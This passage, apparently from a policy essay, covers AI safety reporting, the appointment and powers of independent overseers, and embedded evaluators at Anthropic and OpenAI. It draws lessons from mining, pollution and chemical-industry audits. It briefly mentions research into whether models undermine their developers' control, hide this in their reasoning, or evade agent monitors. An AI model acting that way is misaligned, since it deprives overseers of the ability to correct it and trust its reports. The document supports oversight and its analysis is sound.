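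That trade-off is open to dispute, and Christensen and colleagues do not claim to settle it. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* examined the effects of a different shock, a disaster at another mine in the same state. In the second year afterwards, productivity fell by 11% and accident rates by 18% to 80%. On standard estimates of the value of a life and an injury, the lost output cost about two and a half times as much as the added safety was worth. The calculation would be quite different for an AI developer, since the harm it is trying to prevent could fall on many more people than its own workers. Still, if a company's safety report has no effect on its output or schedule, the report may not be changing much.

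### Why republishing known facts worked

Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company announced an imminent-danger order, its shares fell an average of 0.4% relative to the market over two days. Before the rule, such orders appeared only on the inspectors' website, and share prices did not measurably move. Mutual funds also sold more of their shares when the company itself announced an order. These results are less certain than those on injuries, and several pass only a loose test of statistical significance.

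Managers also had a more personal reason, because senior executives certify a company's financial reports and the rule in effect made them sign their mines' safety records every quarter. They could no longer easily claim ignorance of those records. The study can't separate this pressure from the effect on share prices, but it is why the template includes a signature.

The format probably also helped. In its report for 2014, Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, which most investors would not think of as a mine owner, listed 25 sites in one table. Twenty had nothing to report. One underground coal mine in Wyoming had 47 serious citations, an imminent-danger order and $219,000 in proposed fines. A reader can find the problem in seconds. The law let companies choose the layout, but most used the table that the SEC had suggested.

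AI companies could copy some of this. Anthropic has filed a prospectus with the SEC, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and as a listed company it will have to publish regular financial reports. A page of safety indicators in each report would reach people who don't read technical documents.

The mining companies, however, were publishing violations that government inspectors had found and recorded, and anyone could check a company's table against the inspectors' website. An AI developer would be publishing its own findings. The mining study therefore supports publishing facts that somebody else has verified, but it is much weaker evidence for self-reporting. It also does not cover private companies, which have no share price to protect.

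### Under-reporting

The people who count incidents often have a reason to undercount them. Miners who earn a bonus for a good safety record may keep quiet about a minor injury, so Christensen and colleagues left minor injuries out of their study. Serious injuries are hard to hide, and failing to report them can bring severe penalties, including prison.

Publication can also distort the measurements. When restaurants in one American study had to display their hygiene grades, inspectors became more likely to give scores that only just qualified for a better grade. They were inspecting the same kitchens but knew that more now depended on the result.

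Near misses are especially easy to leave out because no one outside the company has noticed them. Even honest counts are hard to interpret. A rise from 10 near misses to 30 could mean that the work has become more dangerous, or that staff have started to trust the reporting system. Targets for reducing near misses are a bad idea because the easiest way to meet them is to stop recording near misses. It is better to publish how each one was found. A high count is fairly reassuring if the company's own monitoring caught most of them within hours, but even a low count is not reassuring if outsiders discovered them weeks later.

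AI companies have one advantage over mines, because a computer system can log every test and exception automatically, while a mine depends on someone filling in a form. If nobody can edit the logs, a report that takes its counts from them is harder to distort than one that managers compile from memory at the end of the year.

### Boilerplate in the G7's reports

The nearest thing to an international annual report for AI companies comes from the G7, a group of seven large democracies. In 2023 it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then wrote a 39-question questionnaire for companies to describe how they follow the code. The questionnaire opened in February 2025, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round.

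*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on 24 HAIP reports and 110 survey responses from researchers, companies and others. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one concentrated on the organisation's models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other web pages, which a company can change after submitting its report.

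Most answers were general. Companies described programmes for attacking their own models but rarely gave error rates or test scores. They often did not distinguish current practices from plans, so a reader could mistake a planned safeguard for an existing one. Bogen and colleagues found that the developers under the most public scrutiny, which had the most staff to write detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed to documents they had already published.

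The questions were part of the problem. Many were about whether an organisation does something, and a company can answer yes and add a paragraph about its values. Boilerplate is much harder to use in response to a question like "How many of your releases last year had all their tests finished 21 days before launch?"

According to OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants said that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and got their technical, legal and executive teams talking to each other. That is a real benefit, but the evidence is self-reported, and nobody has measured whether any of the companies became safer. The same participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they thought it would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part.

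A candid company will look worse than a secretive one in the first few years of reporting. But, as Bogen and colleagues argue, a careful company's reputation gains nothing from a report that readers can't compare with others. They suggest adding figures, a minimum standard for answers and a note of which parts an outsider has audited. They also want companies to explain how independent their safety teams are from their product teams.

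On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version. It has separate questions for companies that build models, those that build products on them and those that only use them, and it invites organisations to update their reports every year. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had pledged to complete a report (OECD, 2026). The new structure should make the answers easier to compare. Reporting remains voluntary, so a company can still leave out a year in which its figures got worse.

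### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has a more demanding policy, under which it issues a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication and covers every model publicly available on that date. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either by working against their developers' intentions or by automating research.

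For each danger, Anthropic sets out the evidence about what its models can do, the safeguards in place and how much risk remains. It must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report, decisions to start using risky models internally, and any safety goals it missed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. Anthropic can redact it to protect secrets, but must acknowledge each redaction and try to give a reason.

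Between reports, the company promises to publish a risk analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks, the company promises an analysis within 30 days of recognising them.

This covers much of the template, including past goals, test results, changes to safeguards and approval by senior officers. But the policy does not require Anthropic to publish how much staff, money or computing power it devotes to safety, how many days pass between testing and release, how many fixes are overdue, or what objections its staff raised. Internal critics' comments on a draft go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the public may never see them.

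A Risk Report also has a different purpose from an annual safety report. The first one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), is built as an argument. Its section on sabotage, for example, bases its conclusion about the risk on experience with earlier models and on the incentives in training. A new technology requires this kind of argument, but readers need expertise to judge it, which they don't need to understand that a repair is overdue. METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

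The August report shows how readers can overlook an important fact in a long document. It had 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Most of the press coverage focused on Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and on a powerful model that it did not plan to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was that the filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons had not run on conversations with the company's contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

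Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this. But the lapse was still going on when the first Risk Report came out in February, and readers learned about it in August, about four months after it ended. In the template, it would be one line under incidents, with the date it began, the date the company discovered it and the number of conversations, so journalists would not have had to find it in the fourth section.

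The system cards that AI companies publish with each model are even narrower, though they are the right place for test results. A company that releases no models for eight months publishes no system cards in that time, no matter how much it uses new models internally. System cards also don't show whether a company's safety budget has shrunk.

### Yearly or faster

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered the period up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in between. thezvi remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. In November METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that pace, an annual report in 2026 has to cover about as much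 change as two earlier reports did.

A purely annual system would fail because some information would arrive too late. If a company stopped running an important filter in January and published its report the following March, outsiders might not learn of the change for 14 months. Companies need to report incidents within days, and a new model's test results are most useful if they are published before people start relying on the model.

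More frequent reports, however, each cover fewer releases. The invented company had 11 releases in two years, so a typical quarter had one or two. A median of one release is just that release's value, and a jump from no exceptions to two might mean nothing. Frequent reports also make slow changes easy to miss. If safety's share of computing power falls from 12% to 9% over a year, it drops by less than one percentage point each quarter, which looks like noise.

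The mining rules suggest a way to combine the two. Mine owners announce an imminent-danger order within four business days, publish their figures every quarter and repeat them for the whole year in the annual report. An AI developer could work to the same timetable:

- **Within days:** incidents, and exceptions for its most dangerous models.
- **With each release:** test results and the number of days left after the final test.
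- **Every quarter:** a single page with computing power, staff and overdue actions.
- **Every year:** all ten items, with the previous years' figures beside them.

A company's quarterly figures should add up to its annual ones, so that it can't tell the press one thing in spring and say another in its annual report. California already requires incident reports and quarterly summaries, which supply some of this information. But the summaries go to the state, and the law doesn't require companies to publish a yearly account of what they promised and did.

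The annual report is also the right place to answer questions that need a full year's evidence, such as whether the company kept last year's promises and whether its rules got looser overall. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of its procedures about once a year but does not require the company to publish the result. Attaching that result to the annual report would let readers see whether the reviewer and the company agree.

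### A standard format or the company's own

Companies have good reasons to want their own report formats. A developer that lets anyone download its models faces different risks from one that keeps them on its own servers, and a standard format written in 2024 would probably have omitted large groups of AI agents working together. Anthropic's Risk Reports are more informative than any questionnaire partly because the company could decide what needed explaining.

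However, a company that designs its own report can also redesign it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi counts the Risk Reports among the policy's most important commitments, but points out that Anthropic can change the reports' contents at any time. If an indicator gets worse, the easiest response is to drop it from the next report, and a reader of a 186-page document may not notice.

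A workable compromise is a short standard table, perhaps two pages long, followed by as much of the company's own analysis as it likes. The company would have to fill in every line of the table, including the zeros, and explain any blank. It could add indicators freely but would need to give a year's notice before dropping one. An outside body would set the definitions, because a company that can define "overdue" will eventually be tempted to define it in its own favor. The OECD could take this on with a third version of its questionnaire, or a financial regulator could do it. The mine owners' experience suggests that the regulator might not need to make the layout compulsory, since most companies will use a sensible table if someone gives them one.

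## How to appoint, pay and empower an independent overseer

Someone outside the company has to check the figures in an annual safety report, and that overseer's independence depends largely on terms agreed before the first visit. These terms set who appoints and pays the overseer, what the overseer may see, whom staff may talk to, who controls publication, what happens when the company ignores a finding, how long the mandate lasts, and what it covers. The best evidence on appointment and pay comes from an experiment with factories in India.

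### Who appoints the overseer, and who pays

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, introduced yearly pollution audits for factories likely to pollute. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

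The safeguards failed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that factories, auditors and the regulator all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a full one cost about 40,000, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre behind the study. Many auditors had probably skipped some of the tests. Changing auditors every three years didn't help, because each new auditor also needed the factory's business.

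The researchers and the regulator then randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new scheme for 2009 and 2010. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Outside experts repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits, typically within a week. In the second year, the most accurate third of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third earned 35,000.

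Under the old rules, 29% of reports falsely showed that a factory was within the limits. Auditors reported too much dust and soot at 7% of factories, when the true figure was 59%. The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some auditors worked under both schemes at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

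The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for them. The average chimney in the new scheme still emitted more dust and soot than the law allowed.

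Because the experiment changed appointment, pay and rechecking together, it can't show which mattered most, and copying only one of them is likely to achieve less. Proper audits and rechecks added a modest cost of about $580 per factory per year. Research money paid for the central fund, but Duflo and colleagues recommend that factories pay into it in future. A company can pay for its own oversight as long as it doesn't choose the overseer or negotiate the fee.

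Gujarat wrote random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks into its audit scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, the non-profit that funded the study. India's national audit rules, in force since August 2025, also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the rules on authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

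The experiment didn't test who should be able to dismiss an overseer, but the danger is similar. A former member of the American chemical industry trade association's public advisory panel writes in *Environmental Ethics* that the panel ended in 2000 and its successor in 2006. That is one person's account, and it doesn't establish why they ended. Still, an overseer whom the company can remove at will has a reason to be agreeable. Only the outside body that appoints the overseer should be able to dismiss them, and it should publish its reasons.

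Outsiders can sometimes spot a compromised overseer without seeing the contract. Warning signs include a fee too low for the work, an overseer's departure soon after a critical report, and results that cluster just inside a limit. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors reported nearly three-quarters of factories as just below the limit for dust and soot, but the rechecks found only 19% in that range.

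### What the overseer may see

A company that chooses which documents an overseer reads can keep its worst problems out of the findings. The overseer needs access to the original records and the right to arrive unannounced and take measurements. If a report cites only material that the company prepared for it, the overseer probably lacked that access or didn't use it.

Overseers also need freedom to decide where to look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, in which the researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories but chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and could visit the dirtiest ten times. The researchers' model suggests that inspections chosen by the regulator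 reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random.

It makes sense to assign overseers to companies at random, but not to plan all their visits that way. Some random visits are still worthwhile because an overseer can wrongly trust a plant, as the regulator did at Davis-Besse.

### Whether the overseer checks practices or results

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can happen when companies make promises without outside checks, and how little adding checks later may help. The industry's American trade association launched it in 1989, after public opinion had turned against chemical companies, partly because of the accident in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets for reducing pollution, assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association.

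King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and controlled for plant size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period.

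Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to overcome this by using influences on membership that shouldn't directly affect a particular plant's pollution, such as conditions at the company's other plants. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, it estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which had a smaller sample and focused on pollution per employee, found no average change in most tests and increases of 7% to 9% in several others.

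The programme may have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced them by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, which would be about 15% from the same starting point. If the effect is real, it may be partly because an accident damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly affect other people.

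From 2005 the programme required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no detectable average effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents at 1,136. Certification may have had an effect too small to detect, especially on accidents, which are rare. But the contrast with Gujarat suggests that an outsider's presence is not enough on its own.

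One likely explanation is that the programme's original pollution code required each company to keep reducing its waste but didn't set an amount, so a certifier could have confirmed that a plant had a waste programme while its emissions grew. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, measured pollution against a legal limit. An overseer of an AI company could similarly either confirm that the company has a testing procedure or repeat some of the tests.

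### Whom staff may talk to

Employees often know about a problem before anyone writes it down. An overseer who had interviewed only senior managers at NASA before the Columbia accident would probably have heard that there was no undue schedule pressure.

The overseer should choose whom to interview from a full staff list and meet them without managers or company lawyers. Suppose one employee in ten knows about a serious fault. A random sample of twenty employees has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only half of those who know would speak up, the chance of hearing about the fault falls to 64%. If managers choose the twenty, the group might include nobody who knows.

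Fear of retaliation makes employees less likely to talk to the overseer. Boeing certification staff, for example, worried about retaliation if they reported being pressured. Employment contracts should state that confidentiality clauses don't apply to conversations with the overseer, and the overseer should investigate any complaint of retaliation. If no employee approaches the overseer for a year, the overseer should find out whether staff know they're allowed to.

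### Advice, publication and the power to stop work

An adviser tells the company about a danger, and the company decides what to do. An overseer who can publish also tells outsiders, such as investors and legislators, who may then put pressure on the company. An overseer who can stop the work can keep it stopped until someone resolves the problem. Companies may call all of these "oversight", but an overseer can have some of these powers without the rest. NASA's advisory panel, for example, could advise and publish but couldn't delay a launch.

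Publishing the overseer's reports matters most when no authority can act on them, because a confidential report is then only advice. Gujarat's auditors sent confidential reports to the factory and the regulator, and factories still cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them. The company should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets. The overseer should then publish the report, and a third person should settle any dispute over what to remove. A long delay, or a company summary in place of the full report, suggests that the company controls publication.

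An overseer's power to stop work depends on who can restart it. If the chief executive can lift the stop the same afternoon, the overseer has in effect only given advice. An override is less harmful if the executive must sign and publish a written reason. Even a regulator with full legal powers may hesitate to use them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Davis-Besse. While the evidence is still uncertain, a short, limited hold is easier to impose than a broad, open-ended one.

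### What happens when the company ignores a finding

Gujarat's factories once asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't act on them. They lost, but they had a point. Even during the experiment, 26% to 36% of the factories in each group submitted no audit report in a given year, and many went unpunished.

The extra government inspections had a similar weakness. According to a preliminary analysis in the 2013 report, they raised the average number of official citations per factory from 0.15 to 0.35, but did not clearly increase costly penalties such as closure or disconnection from water and electricity. Duflo and colleagues suggested that pollution barely changed because an inspection was still several steps away from a punishment.

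Responsible Care had even weaker enforcement. When King and Lenox wrote, the association that ran it had never expelled a member for failing to meet its requirements. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox concluded that such programmes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it.

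The terms should therefore set out what happens after the overseer reports a finding. The company could have 30 days to set a date for fixing the problem or explain in writing why it disagrees. The overseer would then check the fix and take anything unresolved to the board, then to the public and the regulator. If the same finding appears in two successive reports, these steps may not be working.

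### How long the mandate lasts and what it covers

An overseer who hopes for a second term has some of the same incentives as an auditor who hopes for repeat business. A single fixed term avoids this, but it has to be long enough for the overseer to confirm that a problem has been fixed. If the overseer needs a year to learn the business, the company two years to make a major repair, and the overseer another year to check it, the term should be at least four years. The successor should inherit the files and the list of open findings.

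The company may also define the overseer's remit too narrowly, usually around the last accident. BP's independent expert covered its refineries but not the well that blew out in 2010. The remit should cover every part of the company with a similar hazard, including contractors, and let the overseer ask to extend it. If incidents keep happening in divisions that the overseer can't visit, the remit is probably too narrow.

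### Four objections to independent overseers

Overseers can grow close to the people they watch, and may come to share their assumptions or hope to work for the company later. This problem is known as capture, and evaluators who work inside AI companies are especially vulnerable. The usual remedies are to rotate overseers, restrict them from taking jobs with the company, and have a second team repeat some of their work. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation does little if the company picks the next overseer. Its experiment supports combining random assignment with rechecks. However, the problem there was mostly commercial pressure rather than capture, and the improved reports still clustered slightly below the limits.

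Rechecks work best when an overseer makes many visits. In Gujarat, an audit team could take on up to 15 factories, which meant 45 visits a year. If each visit had a 20% chance of being rechecked, a team that always lied would have about a one in 23,000 chance of escaping every recheck that year. An overseer who made four visits a year would have a 41% chance of escaping. When there are few visits, a second team should recheck part of every one.

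Another objection is that outsiders don't understand the technology well enough. Qualifications alone don't solve this, since Gujarat's auditors had the right degrees and still filed false reports. A better remedy is a mixed team of permanent staff who know how to investigate and specialists on loan from the industry. The specialists should not examine their own employer or a close rival. Peer inspection of nuclear plants works partly in this way, and its long survival is encouraging, but nobody has isolated the effect of the borrowed specialists.

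Overseers can also delay useful work, and they rarely suffer when a good product arrives late. Their terms of appointment can limit this by setting deadlines and capping holds. A cap of two holds a year, each up to 14 days, would stop work for at most 28 days, or about 8% of the year. The overseer would need approval from a regulator or court to stop work for longer. There is little evidence for this remedy. The power to stop work has lasted in the Navy's submarine programme, but the Navy has no commercial rivals.

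Finally, managers may take less care if they think safety is now the overseer's job. King and Lenox described a related danger, that a company could use membership of Responsible Care as a "smoke screen" and cite it after an accident as proof of good practice. Heavier polluters tended to be members, which fits this explanation, but they may also have joined to learn from others. The best remedy is to leave the burden of proof with managers, so that they sign for the safety of the work and the overseer only tests their evidence. The mine disclosure rule offers some support for this, since it effectively made executives sign for their mines' safety records.

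### A checklist for scoring an arrangement

An arrangement can be scored 0, 1 or 2 on each line, based on its written terms and, where possible, on what happened the last time the overseer found something serious. The lowest score is worth checking before the total. Gujarat's original scheme would have scored well for access and penalties, because auditors could measure pollution inside factories and the regulator could close them. But it would have scored zero for appointment and pay, which was enough to make the reports unreliable.

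| Choice | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The company controls both | The company needs an outsider's consent | An outside body controls both and publishes its reasons |
| Pay | The company negotiates the fee | The company pays a fee that an outsider sets | A central fund pays a fixed fee that covers the work |
| Access | The company chooses the documents | The overseer can demand any record | The overseer can also take measurements and arrive unannounced |
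| Staff | Managers choose who speaks | The overseer chooses, but managers know who spoke | Staff can speak privately, with protection from retaliation |
| Publication | The company decides | The overseer publishes, but the company decides what to remove | The overseer publishes, and a third person settles disputes |
| Ignored findings | Nothing happens | The company must reply publicly by a deadline | An outsider can also stop the work or impose a penalty |
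| Mandate | The company can end or narrow it | The term is fixed, but the remit covers only one site or the last accident | The term is long enough to check repairs, and the remit covers every similar hazard |

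## Outside evaluators and auditors at AI companies

In late 2026, AI companies choose most of the outsiders who examine them, so most of these outsiders do badly on the first item of that checklist. Some do much better on access and publication. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff, but on very different terms.

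### From pledge to contract

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his first essay on pacing AI development, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this and give the evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that they should have editorial independence.

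According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating on 5 October for strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators. The story relied on anonymous sources, and both companies disputed parts of it. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

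The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to their rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Supervision would make it almost impossible for evaluators to talk privately with staff, and the ban would shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

### METR inside Anthropic

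Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

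METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. These are the strongest publication rights that any AI company is known to have given an embedded evaluator.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom bank regulators keep permanently inside the largest banks. Like those inspectors, METR has daily access, but it is there by invitation. The law requires the inspectors' presence, and a bank can't send them away.

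METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less but can still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic therefore decides when a new evaluator has earned the right to publish criticism without its permission.

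Anthropic's first announced partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Anthropic said embedded evaluators could check that a company was keeping its safety commitments, which no outsider has been able to do properly. It acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what the evaluators should see or how they should report it.

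The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports. This is a partial check on the choice of evaluator, because the trust's members hold no shares and so have less reason than managers to prefer a lenient reviewer. Under the checklist, such a review would score one point out of two for appointment, because the company needs someone else's consent. But Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, and the rule covers only reviews of Risk Reports, which are only part of what an embedded team might examine.

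### What METR found under the earlier terms

METR published findings about Anthropic on 20 October and 5 November, soon after the October announcement, but neither set shows how the new arrangement works. The November work began well before the September pledge, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that it is separate from the embedded programme. The terms of the November reviews let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public.

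METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year by then. In its review of the first Risk Report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions. Although its rights were limited, METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake Anthropic's own reviewers had missed. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and published one review of the original and another of the planned changes.

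METR's review of 20 October covered the August Risk Report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings (models pursuing their own aims where this could do great damage). According to thezvi, METR questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low.

The two documents of 5 November were more uncomfortable for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models covered by the August report, which had a cut-off of 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of the report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's work was speeding up.

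The other document assessed the speed-up itself, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with staff. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

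The estimate of 1.9 is just short of the doubling in speed that Anthropic uses as one test for the threshold, and the interval extends well above and below that doubling. The estimate is also for October, while the review asked about models from July. These figures therefore support little more than the word "plausible". According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, went further and said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

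METR could give its opinion, but Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to its policy. Twenty-five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced its pause on releasing new advanced models. METR's findings may have contributed to the decision, but nothing published so far shows that they did.

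### The redactions

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR thinks and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. The redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have indicated whether the acceleration in AI R&D was likely to continue.

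McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger that worried METR. He added that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his.

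The argument about a roadmap is serious. If Anthropic has found a way to double the speed of its research, publishing the method could help a less careful rival do the same. But the argument also favours the company's commercial interests, and it could justify removing almost anything interesting. McCandlish gave both reasons, and an outsider can't tell which one accounts for a particular redaction.

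Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that contradicted Anthropic's own report, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. That counts in favour of the arrangement. But the finding was not entirely bad for business, because it appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and some investors welcome evidence that a company is improving its products twice as fast.

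The new terms should make it easier for METR to publish its evidence, because Anthropic can now redact only narrow categories of information. How much easier depends on how Anthropic interprets those categories. In its October announcement, it gave information about computing power and training as examples of what is too sensitive to publish, and most of the evidence about faster research probably concerns one or the other.

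### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations, each covering a different subject.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo lists four questions: whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so while OpenAI was using them internally, and whether their written reasoning would reveal it.

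METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents, but have not yet decided what it will cover.

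Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine some of OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. A longer assessment is due in early 2027. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though the company will also publish some of them. Goodfire's work could be valuable, but it looks more like consulting than oversight.

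The table compares the terms of four arrangements at the two companies.

| Choice | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anthropic chose it | Anthropic chose it | OpenAI chose it | OpenAI chose it and approves each team member |
| Pay | No fee | Anthropic pays | Unclear | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
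| Access | Similar to risk assessment staff | More limited than METR's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Still unsettled when announced | Approved staff only, unless OpenAI agrees to others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Publication | No approval needed, and METR can dispute redactions | Anthropic can approve reports from new evaluators | Two reports, with redactions | Own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
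| Power to stop work | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

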